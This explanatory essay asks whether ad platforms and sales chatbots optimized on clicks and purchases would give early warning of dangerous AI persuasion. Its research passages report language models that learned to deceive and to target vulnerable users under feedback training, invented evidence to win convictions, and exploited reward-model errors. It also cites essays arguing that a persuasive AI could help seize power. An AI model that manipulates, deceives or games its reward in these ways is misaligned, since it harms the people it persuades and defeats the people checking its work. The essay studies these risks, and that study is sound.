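# Commercial conversion optimization as an indicator of dangerous AI persuasion

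## What is conversion optimization, and what would count as dangerous persuasion?

Conversion optimization means adjusting the content of a commercial message, or who sees it, so that more people do what the advertiser wants. The action must be one a computer can record, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a submitted enquiry, and marketers call each recorded instance a conversion. Platforms such as Google and Meta automate this at very large scale. More recently, companies have extended it to AI agents that talk with customers.

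People who study AI risk are interested in conversion optimization because it gives software constant feedback on whether somebody acted. If AI systems became dangerously good at changing minds, the first signs might appear in this industry, because it counts every sale. Judging whether that is likely requires knowing how conversion optimization works and defining "dangerously good".

### How the loop works

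An online shop that sells hiking boots might give an advertising platform a picture, a line of text and a weekly budget, and set purchases as the goal. It would also add code to its order page that reports every sale to the platform.

When a woman opens a social media app, the platform instantly runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach her. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by Meta staff, describes how that company picks the winner. Its system combines the advertiser's bid with an estimate of the ad's quality and a machine-learned prediction of how likely she is to do what the advertiser wants. Suppose an ad for boots wins, and she clicks and buys a pair. The sale is reported to the platform, and the prediction model shifts a little, so that people who resemble her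 get a higher estimated chance of buying boots. If she scrolls past instead, the estimate moves the other way. The next auction uses the updated model. Google's help page *Smart Bidding* describes the same principle in the company's automated bidding, which aims for conversions in "each and every auction" using signals such as device, location and time of day.

The system does more of whatever preceded sales and less of whatever didn't, so nobody needs to know why the woman bought.

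The loop can change who sees the ad, as it did here. It can also change what the ad says. The shop supplies five headlines, or software writes fifty, and the budget shifts towards the one that more buyers saw. In a chatbot, the loop can change how the whole conversation goes, because a sales agent can ask what the boots are for, respond to a worry about the price and choose each sentence based on the last reply. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes one such agent, Javo, whose makers trained it on transcripts of real commercial conversations in which buyers hesitate, object, compare and then buy or leave. They hypothesized that general-purpose assistants are passive salespeople because they lack such data. Advertising inside general-purpose assistants is a separate and newer business.

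### Why rising sales need not mean better persuasion

New wording or a better-run conversation can make a system more persuasive, but choosing a better audience raises sales without making the message more convincing. *SalesLoop* (2026) reports an example, a system that learned from past results how to rank sales leads for human specialists but did not write their pitches. In a 160-day trial in two provincial markets, conversions rose by 4.7 percent in one and 8.7 percent in the other.

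A second complication is that the usual sales reports can credit an ad with sales it did not cause. Suppose that 10,000 random people see the boot ad and 50 of them buy, while 300 buy among 10,000 people who searched for boots last week and saw the same ad. The platform may attribute all 300 sales to the ad, because attribution means crediting a conversion to an ad that the buyer saw or clicked earlier. But if 280 of those people would have bought boots anyway, the ad caused only 20 sales. The extra conversions that a message causes are called its incremental lift. An advertiser can measure this lift by withholding the ad from a randomly chosen part of the audience and comparing that group's conversion rate with everyone else's.

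Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, express the gap as a rate:

non-incremental share = 1 − (incremental lift ÷ attributed conversions)

For the boot shop that is 1 − 20/300, or about 93 percent. The researchers work at TikTok and counted each new user of the app as a conversion. Across several markets, they found that attributed new users consistently exceeded the number that experiments could confirm. Statistical methods do not easily correct this overcounting. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to recover the results of 663 randomized Facebook experiments without using the control groups, drawing on more than 5,000 facts about each user. In the experiments, the median campaign raised purchases and similar final-stage outcomes by 5 percent, but the two statistical methods gave medians of 24 and 64 percent. Meta now offers advertisers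 an "incremental" attribution setting alongside the standard one, but Social Media Today reports that it relies on models that predict whether an ad caused a conversion, so the result is still an estimate.

The winning ad in an ordinary A/B test on Meta may have won because it reached people who were likelier to buy. These tests compare two versions of a campaign, with no group that sees no ads, and the delivery software sends each version to the people it expects to respond. Burtch and colleagues checked 181,890 such tests and found that 22 percent of the measured differences between the two audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a difference that matters. In 3,204 lift tests, which do have a control group, the figure was 0.16 percent.

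Better targeting can produce a genuine lift in conversions by showing the same ad to more people it can sway. To show that a system has become more persuasive, an experimenter therefore has to hold the audience constant and vary only the message.

### What "superhuman persuasion" means

Much of the public debate goes back to an October 2023 social media post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He did not define "superhuman" in the post. The copy of the post on the University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* shows 3.7 million views. News outlets soon reported the prediction, including Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023).

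Researchers measure a message's persuasive effect as the difference it makes to an attitude or action compared with a control group, usually in percentage points. Attitude persuasion changes what people say they believe or support, while behavioural persuasion changes what they do, such as buying, signing or donating. Both kinds can be divided into at least three levels of power.

At the lowest level, an AI is about as persuasive as ordinary people. Expert-surpassing persuasion means persuading more effectively than the most skilled humans under the same conditions. Overriding persuasion is a much stronger capability: persuading most people on matters they care about, even when they resist. A system can clearly beat experts and still be far from controlling what people think, because experts don't have that control either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg,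 Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI led champion debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

Some people doubt that the strongest level is possible. *levels of superpersuasion*, a forum essay, describes a longer scale, from an ordinary salesperson through history's most charismatic leaders to hypnotic influence and total control of behaviour. Its author would be surprised by anything more persuasive than a charismatic leader who could address vast numbers of people individually. The author argues that a text or audio channel limits even a great intelligence, much as a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces.

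Much of the dispute over Altman's prediction arises because people use "superhuman persuasion" to mean both surpassing experts and overriding people. Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 414*, announced that "Superpersuasion is here" after a language model outdid people at steering others towards right or wrong answers in an experiment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, used the same word in the heading of an account of the contest with experts. Yet Krywko (2025), in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, judged that chatbots "fell far short" of superhuman persuasiveness in a study of nearly 80,000 people. The models shifted political attitudes by 9.4 points on average, against roughly 6.1 for static written messages. Krywko was comparing chatbots with written text and dystopian fears, so the verdict counts against overriding persuasion but leaves open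 whether a skilled human would have done better. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) concluded that events had proved Altman right, citing the dangers of chatbots that appeal to users by seeming to understand them.

### Which of these would be dangerous?

Overriding persuasion would be dangerous in anyone's hands. It is harder to judge a system that is only somewhat more persuasive than the best humans. *slightly super persuasion will do*, another forum essay, argues that such a system would already be dangerous. Lenin and Bonaparte took over states with human abilities, and an AI could back many ambitious people at once, or win over the head of an AI company. One objection is that such figures depended on wars and crises that no speaker can create. The essay replies that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or help cause one.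 This is a reason to take the middle level seriously, though the historical cases show only that a few people succeeded, and many others with the same ambitions failed.

The danger depends on exposure as well as persuasive skill. Exposure means whether, how often and for how long people encounter a persuasive message or system. A chatbot no more convincing than a friend could matter a great deal if hundreds of millions of people asked its advice every day.

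The strength of an influence also doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Persuasion by reasons gives a person something to weigh, as when the sales agent points out that a higher boot supports a weak ankle. Manipulation works by deceiving the person or exploiting a weakness, as when the agent warns that only two pairs are left while two thousand sit in the warehouse. The distinction depends on the method, whatever the purpose or the quality of the product, so a lie about stock levels is manipulative even if the boots are excellent. Some people classify cases by purpose instead. The University of Birmingham page suggests that manipulation can be good when the cause is good, and quotes Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind on persuading people to eat better.

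The distinction matters for conversion optimization because both sales are logged the same way, as one conversion. Unless someone adds a penalty for deception, the optimization loop will favour false scarcity wherever it increases sales, even if no one intends this. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Intent is left out on purpose, because a system may persuade people of things that its designers never had in mind.

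### What makes a good indicator

An indicator is something observable that stands in for something people cannot observe directly or cannot observe yet. A good indicator changes early enough for people to respond. It should also change whenever the danger is real, so that a flat line is reassuring, and only then, so that a change is evidence of danger. Raw sales figures do badly on this last criterion because they also rise with better targeting, the Christmas season, or a more generous attribution rule. They could also stay flat despite a real danger if a system became skilled at shifting political views but nobody used it to sell anything.

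Two camps disagree about how well commercial results would indicate dangerous persuasion. One expects them to give early warning because they would reflect growing persuasive skill. Ad platforms and sales agents get quick feedback from people spending real money, and companies pay for every improvement, so the skill should develop there first. Much of it should then transfer to other tasks, such as changing political views. The other camp expects commercial results to improve without any increase in danger. Many purchases are low-involvement decisions, meaning that little is at stake and the buyer brings little thought and no loyalty to them. A system that learns to influence these decisions may learn nothing about changing convictions. This camp also doubts that any technique changes people's minds very much. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future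 of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worried that a model in conversation with the whole world might subtly convince people of things without anyone intending it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade". A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that because persuading others has long affected human reproductive success, human minds are far better tuned for it than for mathematics, so machines should take longer to surpass people at it. The same commenter concedes that language models are already somewhat persuasive and that training by trial and reward could probably make them more so.

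## Why might dangerous persuasion appear first in systems trained on real purchases?

Some people expect commerce to give early warning because an advertising platform's software learns continuously from huge amounts of real behaviour. The platform's owner also has money and people's attention, and the software can learn to manipulate people even if nobody at the company wants it to. AI safety researchers were making a version of this argument by 2021. They reasoned that persuasion suits machine learning because each attempt is short and its result is easy to record, though they also thought people had probably exaggerated the influence of existing social media. Burtell and Woodside added that companies have good economic reasons to avoid AI systems that state obvious falsehoods, but much less reason to avoid systems that state plausible ones.

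Kopp (2026) argues in *The Persuasion Pipeline* that ad platforms learn from billions of interactions which emotional appeals work on which users, and that no outsider oversees the tactics they discover. Jeff Chester runs the Center for Digital Democracy, the campaign group behind the study. He said of teenagers and chatbots: "Every exchange teaches the system how to sell to the next child." Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) predicts that AI companies will profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers. A writer for the technology publication Every expected ads to become "superhuman" very soon, meaning better than any a human marketer could make from the same brief.

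These are forecasts, and the premises behind them are not equally strong.

### Purchases as a signal

A purchase costs the buyer money, unlike a survey answer. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also points out that when surveys ask people to judge how persuasive a message is, their judgments rarely match its real effect. The paper criticizes OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgments when it assessed its o1 model. A shop's order page avoids this problem because it records what people bought.

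But the reward comes quickly, which limits what a system can learn. If the platform counts only sales within a few days of an ad, software gets no credit for producing a lasting change of conviction. A system learns much faster from rewards that arrive in minutes than from rewards that arrive in months, and the researchers who made the case in 2021 saw this as an advantage. However, the system is learning how to get a quick decision. A company could instead reward subscription renewals a year later, though the feedback would be slower and scarcer.

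The credit for sales is also noisy. Attribution overcounts, so software trained on attributed sales earns rewards for finding people who were about to buy anyway. Training on incremental lift, the additional sales the software causes, would be better, but lift can't be determined from a single sales record, and measuring it takes a large experiment.

### What a billion trials can teach

Statisticians have a standard formula for how large. *n* is the number of people needed in each of two groups, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (how widely it varies from person to person), and δ is the smallest difference the experimenter wants to detect:

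n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ² ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls the short version a widely adopted rule of thumb. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a purchase, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who buy.

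| Outcome | σ | δ | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude on a 100-point scale | 30 points | 1 point | 14,400 |
| Purchase, when 2% buy | 0.14 | 0.002 (a 10% relative gain) | 78,400 |
| Purchase, when 2% buy | 0.14 | 0.0002 (a 1% relative gain) | 7,840,000 |

A 1 percent relative gain here means that 2.02 percent of people buy instead of 2 percent. Only a very large platform can detect this. A boot shop that split its 100,000 monthly visitors into two equal groups could, after a month, reliably detect only gains of about 12.5 percent or more. Academics would find such small gains even harder to detect. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one chatbot conversation on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, at about $2.39. At that price the attitude experiment would cost around $69,000 and the largest purchase experiment $37 million. The purchase experiment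 would also need far more people than the roughly 110,000 active users Prolific has in the United States.

By the same arithmetic, each purchase record provides little information. When 2 percent of people buy, 98 records in 100 show only that the person didn't buy. A billion ad views would be enough for only about 64 separate comparisons that could detect a 1 percent relative difference in purchase rate.

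Detecting the sales gain takes far more people than detecting the attitude shift, partly because the table compares effects of different sizes. The one-point shift in attitude is about 0.033 standard deviations, and the 1 percent sales gain is about 0.0014. An ad that raised the purchase rate from 2 percent to 2.47 percent would have as large an effect, in standard deviations, as the attitude shift, and an experimenter could detect it with the same 14,400 people. Experimenters need huge samples to detect the small gains that platforms usually pursue, but even a medium-sized company could notice if a commercial system became dramatically more persuasive.

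Platforms can also learn more from weak records by pooling them. The model in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned from the past performance of many different ads, so it could pick up patterns in effective wording even when no single ad had enough data to reveal them. Pooling works best for patterns that hold across many products and people. It helps less with the individually tailored tactics that Kopp fears most, because fewer records are relevant to each tactic.

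### Feedback that never stops

Meta's Advantage+ can adjust a campaign at hours when a human salesperson would be off work. Fast Company Middle East reports that it runs 24 hours a day, moving an advertiser's budget towards whatever is performing well. Meta has also automated some of the engineering. Meta (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes changes to the models that rank ads, launches the training jobs, fixes failures and uses the results to plan the next experiment, while people supervise the main decisions. In its first production use, the agent's changes doubled average accuracy over the baseline across six models.

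That is fast progress, but only in targeting, because these models predict who will respond to an ad. The format is also narrow, since testing even millions of headlines and pictures does not train software to answer an objection.

Conversation removes that limit, and companies were optimizing conversations for a metric well before today's chatbots. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first built by Microsoft in Asia, whose designers optimized it for the number of turns in each session. An in-house study reported 23 turns per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Kopp expects commercial chatbots to go further by reacting to a user's hesitation, remembering what worked last time and choosing tactics such as scarcity or social proof to suit the person. By Kopp's count, seven of nine large companies are confirmed or likely to be showing ads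 in AI chats, using the chats to target ads elsewhere, or both.

Kopp infers much of this from how the products work, since outsiders cannot inspect which tactics the products have learned. Public field evidence is thin even for ordinary AI-written ads. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, in which El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested personalized ads in real delivery, describes the real-world effectiveness of such messages as "largely underexplored".

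### The money at stake

Burtell and Woodside report that advertisers worldwide spent more than $700 billion in 2021, about 0.75 percent of the world's economic output, while political advertising before the 2020 US election came to just over $14 billion. Google alone has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, according to Schneier on Security. If money determines where persuasive technology develops first, it will likely develop first in commerce. Clark expects advertising and marketing to become far more effective if the market alone decides who gets persuasive AI, perhaps in ways that harm other people.

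Yet companies will pay for very small improvements. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 424*, called the 6.7 percent rise in click-through rate in Facebook's ad-text trial "a big deal" and compared it to McDonald's making its beef patties 6.7 percent tastier at no extra cost. The New Modality's *A Semi-Technical Investigation Into Whether Artificial Intelligence Can Control Our Minds (Yet)* uses a similar example to argue for calm. Pinterest reported a 48 percent jump in engagement from more relevant recommendations, but this was a rise from about 10 clicks to 15 in every 1,000. A business can double its sales while almost everybody who sees its ad behaves as before. Large budgets therefore make companies likely to find whatever gains exist, but they are poor evidence that large gains exist.

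### Attention and the cost of reaching people

Exposure is probably the platforms' greatest advantage, and Chen and colleagues focused their study on it. They asked whether a political campaign that had to pay to reach voters could persuade them more cheaply with a chatbot than with ordinary advertising.

Two experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total first compared chatbots with a video and ads among people who were already paying attention. In the first, some people chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. Both methods raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The second experiment covered three issues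 and compared a newer model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again had no consistent advantage.

The researchers then estimated what each method would cost outside the laboratory:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds

For traditional campaigning, the researchers used YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. People watch ads less carefully at home than in a paid experiment, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain at home. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which cut the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one viewer in 2,000. Showing the ad to 2,000 viewers at 5 cents each costs the $100.

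They bought ads on Meta inviting people to talk to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for computing. The cost fell to $2.64 when they offered people a dollar to take part, and to $2.39 when they recruited on Prolific. The researchers assumed that one conversation in 20 would persuade someone, as in the experiment, so each persuaded voter would cost $74, $53 or $48, respectively.

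The chatbot looks cheaper than the ads because Chen and colleagues used the most pessimistic estimate for the ads and made no deduction for the chatbot, a difference they acknowledge. With the median estimate of 14 percent, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

They also judged chatbots much harder to scale, because people have to choose to talk to one. Reaching everyone on Prolific would win only about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes, but that estimate again uses the 1 percent assumption, and using the median instead would raise it to nearly 300,000.

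The calculation changes if a chatbot already has a billion weekly users. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's assistant had passed a billion monthly users, counting people who used it inside the company's other apps. The operator of such a service doesn't have to recruit anyone, so it pays only the 5 cents for computing. On the researchers' assumptions, the cost per persuaded voter falls from at least $48 to $1. If only 14 percent of the effect survives outside the laboratory, the cost is about $7. The YouTube ads would cost the same if their effect shrank equally, because an ad view also costs 5 cents. Owning the audience would therefore make the chatbot about as cheap as ordinary advertising. To be much cheaper, it would need less expensive computing, stronger arguments or repeated conversations.

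Repeated conversations are the most likely source of a large advantage. Chen and colleagues tested a single chat but expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Burtell and Woodside imagine an AI companion that recommends a restaurant because the restaurant has paid, and later asks what its user thought of a political debate and casts doubt on one of the candidates. People also reveal a lot to chatbots. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. In an essay reprinted by DT Next, Hitzig wrote that users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", and that advertising based on it could manipulate them in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand.

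But people open a chatbot for their own purposes. Someone who asks for a soup recipe and gets a speech on immigration will probably notice, and may leave. Even if a chatbot has a billion users, not all of them will be willing to discuss politics with it. An equally popular chatbot with no ads and no training on sales would also have the same reach, so reach is a reason to watch every very popular assistant. It is a reason to watch commercial assistants in particular only if training on sales makes them better at persuasion or more likely to manipulate.

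### Manipulation that nobody intended

Most of the evidence that training AI systems on user responses, such as purchases, can make them more willing to manipulate comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded language models for approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behavior.

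Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion more directly. They had small language models play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger model played the juror and, after each of three rounds, gave the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. With jurors who began at 10 percent, training increased the average rise from 49 percentage points to 86 in one model and from 37 to 86 in another. Invented evidence also increased, from about one false claim per trial to more than six.

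Nobody had asked the models to lie, but false claims and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a changed verdict. So were some honest tactics, such as logical argument, and the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest. The trained models also invented more facts when selling a house, a task they had not trained on. As training went on, they became worse at recognizing their own inventions as false, even when asked directly, so some of this was not deliberate deception.

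A simulated juror is an easy target, however, because it cannot look up a claim, return a purchase or write a bad review. Companies also have reputations to protect, and regulators can fine them for deceptive advertising. Schneier on Security suggests that AI companies selling subscriptions will have to earn their customers' trust, which gives them a commercial reason for restraint.

These limits have gaps. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, does not evaluate vague boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers discount them. Burtell and Woodside point out that people may believe the same boast from an assistant they trust. Platforms can also make money from fraud. Wass (2026), in *The Next Dark Pattern*, writes that Meta has estimated that fraudulent ads bring in 10 percent of its advertising revenue, some $16 billion a year.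 Outside advertisers commit those frauds, so the figure is not evidence of what Meta's own software has learned, but it suggests that a company can tolerate a lot of deception despite concern for its brand. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which found that optimizing language models for market success can make them misaligned, notes that the public usually bears the harm unless a court holds the company liable.

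Companies can also penalize deception directly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews research on AI agents that trade in online marketplaces, where honesty tends to decline once it is no longer profitable, and proposes that marketplace operators penalize dishonest agents through their reputations. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining instructions about acceptable tactics with a penalty for unacceptable ones, but still found it hard to reduce manipulation without losing persuasive power. A penalty based on refunds and complaints would be cheaper to run, but it would catch only the manipulation that customers notice, and the software would still be rewarded for the rest.

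## What have ad systems trained on clicks and sales achieved so far?

In July 2025, Meta researchers released *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. The paper describes AdLlama, a language model trained on people's responses to ads, and a randomized test of it on nearly 35,000 advertisers.

AdLlama works inside a Meta tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types some ad text, and the model suggests rewrites, which the advertiser can edit or ignore. The advertiser then picks up to five versions to run, and Meta's delivery software shows the best-performing ones more often.

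### How past clicks trained the model

When Meta launched the tool in November 2023, its model only imitated example rewrites. Engineers had trained a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, on ads that a larger model had rewritten following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". A second version also learned from rewrites by human contractors. Neither version was trained on data about which ads people clicked.

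The researchers got that information from old campaigns. Many advertisers had tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture, title and targeting settings. Whenever one text had a higher click-through rate than another, the two became a training example. They collected about 7 million such pairs, using only English texts with at least 2,000 views each.

With these pairs they trained a reward model, a program that gives any ad text a score, *r*. The difference between two scores determines the probability that the first text will get the higher click-through rate:

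P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. Training adjusted the scores until the probabilities fitted the recorded winners as closely as possible.

On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of its errors were unavoidable. At a click-through rate of 3 percent, 2,000 views produce roughly 60 clicks, and chance typically shifts that count by seven or eight. With so few views, a text that was truly 6.7 percent better than its rival would come out ahead only about 64 percent of the time. Meta's software may also have shown the two texts to different kinds of people, as Burtch and colleagues found in the company's ordinary A/B tests. Even so, training on 7 million comparisons made the model only slightly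 better than guessing at predicting which wording people would click.

The researchers then tuned the language model by reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. AdLlama wrote new versions of existing ads, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted AdLlama to make high-scoring text more likely. The algorithm tried to maximize this quantity:

score − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

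The two penalties, weighted by β and α, kept AdLlama's writing close to the original model's and stopped it from becoming long-winded. But after a certain number of training steps, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant while their scores kept rising, probably because AdLlama had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers used a second reward model and a small set of human judgments to help choose a version from before the decline.

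AdLlama had a single round of training on ads written by people and never learned from the performance of its own ads. It therefore lacked the continuous feedback that leads some people to expect dangerous persuasion from commercial systems. The researchers suggest adding that feedback, which would let a model try new kinds of ads and perhaps discover tactics that no advertiser had used. They also built AdLlama from a small model that is now several generations old. A current model with continuous feedback might do much better, but the trial can't show by how much.

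### What the trial found

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 17,217 US advertisers to AdLlama and another 17,632 to the second imitation model. They counted views and clicks in Facebook's mobile feed for all of these advertisers' new ads that sought an immediate response, such as a click, a purchase or a sign-up. These ads came in about 640,000 variations.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 percent higher than those without it, about 3.3 percent instead of 3.1, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 13 percent, so the true gain could be almost nothing or twice the estimate. The gap was about 13 percent before the researchers adjusted for each advertiser's past click-through rate, industry, budget and other characteristics.

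AdLlama's users also created more text variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, although they did not create more ads. The researchers take this 18.5 percent increase as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the gain in clicks harder to interpret, because they give the delivery software more texts to choose from. Some of the additional clicks may have come from better selection among texts, or from a better match between texts and people, rather than from better writing. The trial cannot separate these effects because it randomized advertisers and left the delivery software running as usual.

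The researchers used the click-through rate as a stand-in for the conversion rate because purchases are so rare that conversion data would have been much noisier. But a text that arouses curiosity can attract clicks from people who don't intend to buy. Even if the extra visitors were as interested as the others, and 2 percent of them bought something, the 20 extra clicks per 10,000 views would produce less than one extra sale.

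Both groups of advertisers had access to an AI model, so the 6.7 percent gain is relative to an earlier AI model. The trial did not compare AdLlama with a professional copywriter or measure the ads' incremental lift.

### AI ads against human ads

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compares AI-generated ads with ads by human experts in two studies of which ads people prefer. In the first, 400 participants saw ads designed to appeal to people high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. They preferred the AI's ads 51.1 percent of the time, a statistical tie. This is mild evidence against the fear that AI will soon find the perfect ad for each personality, though the study covered only two traits.

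The second study, with 800 participants, dropped the tailoring and used four general principles of persuasion: authority, consensus (other people approve of the product), scarcity, and cognition (how easily people process a message). Participants chose the AI's ads 59.1 percent of the time. The ads did best with authority, at 63.0 percent, and consensus, at 62.5 percent. If each principle accounted for an equal share of the choices, the AI's ads averaged about 55 percent on the other two.

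When participants correctly recognized an ad as AI-generated, their preference for it fell by 21.2 percentage points. Meguellati and colleagues still consider the AI's advantage robust, because participants preferred its ads overall and 29.4 percent chose AI content knowing it was AI-generated. But the size of the drop suggests that clear labels could remove much of the advantage.

These studies avoid one weakness of the Facebook trial, because no delivery software chose the audience. But they measured which ads people said they preferred, and a person can prefer an ad without buying the product. The results are good evidence that AI can write ads that people like more than an expert's, but weak evidence about sales.

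### How much an ordinary ad does

A gain of 5 or 10 percent in an ad's effectiveness is hard to interpret without knowing how effective the ad was before. The best guide is probably the 663 Facebook experiments that Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer analysed. They found that ads produced a median rise of 29 percent in early steps, such as viewing a web page, 18 percent in intermediate steps, and 5 percent in purchases and similar outcomes. Ads move people towards easy actions much more than towards buying, which is another reason to be careful about treating clicks as sales.

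If 2 percent of people would buy without seeing an ad, a 5 percent lift brings the figure to 2.1 percent. The ad has gained 10 buyers for every 10,000 people it reached.

Television ads seem to be similarly weak. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands and estimated that 10 percent more advertising would raise the median brand's sales by about 0.14 percent. For more than 80 percent of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money.

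Many advertisers cannot tell whether their ads work. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 field experiments with large US retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser whose campaign appeared to break even might have lost half the money it spent or made a 50 percent profit.

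An ad's effect on sales is hard to measure, mainly because spending varies so much from person to person. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, customers spend $7 on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and half of each sale is profit. To earn a 25 percent return, the ads must raise average spending by 35 cents. Detecting that increase takes about 735,000 people per group, by the sample-size formula used for the purchase experiments above. Telling a 25 percent return from breaking even requires detecting a difference of 7 cents, which takes about 18 million people per group.

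Statistical methods also cannot easily replace such large experiments. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on 15 Facebook experiments with 500 million user observations. The methods often failed to reproduce the experimental results, because even detailed data on people's characteristics and behaviour did not fully capture what made them likely to buy.

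Suppose, then, that a very successful boot campaign raises the share of people who buy from 2 percent to 2.5. This 0.5-point lift is five times the size of the median effect at the same starting rate, and it means 50 extra buyers per 10,000 people reached. Now a better AI model makes the ad 5 percent more effective:

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 2.5 more buyers

The ad now gains 52.5 buyers instead of 50 for every 10,000 people who see it. An experiment comparing the old ad with the new one would need about 6.2 million people in each group to detect this difference reliably. But the new ad would produce 25,000 more sales than the old one if 100 million people saw it.

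### The gains Meta and Google report

Meta's own figures are larger than 5 percent. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes an October announcement that improvements to ad ranking produced 8.3 percent more ad clicks and 15.7 percent more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

All three improvements highlighted in the announcement concern delivery, the choice of which ads to show to whom. One system, Andromeda, now selects from a wider range of products when making its initial list of candidates for a user. Another uses more of each person's history with ads, and a third predicts who will be interested in a new ad that few people have seen. None of them changes an ad's content. If the two percentages cover the same ads, conversions per click rose by about 7 percent, as one would expect if the software had become better at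 finding likely buyers.

The second of these systems is GEM, short for Generative Ads Model. Despite its name, it predicts clicks and conversions and does not write ads. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)* that it is too large and slow to run each time somebody opens an app, so Meta transfers what it has learned to the smaller models that choose the ads. They credit it with 18.9 percent more conversions and a 12 percent higher click-through rate across Meta's apps. They also report further gains "for targeted users" over the past year, of 5.8 percent on Facebook, 4.1 percent on Instagram and 1.6 percent in conversions outside Meta's apps.

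Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, lists what Meta leaves out. The company does not give the baseline for the two main figures, the period they cover or the method of averaging. It does not say whether they come from live tests or from calculations on stored data, or who the "targeted users" are. Nor do the figures fit neatly with those that Meta has given investors, which Rijo and PPC Land have followed:

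| Period | Gains Meta attributed to new ad-ranking models |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | About 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.6% higher conversion rate outside Meta's apps |
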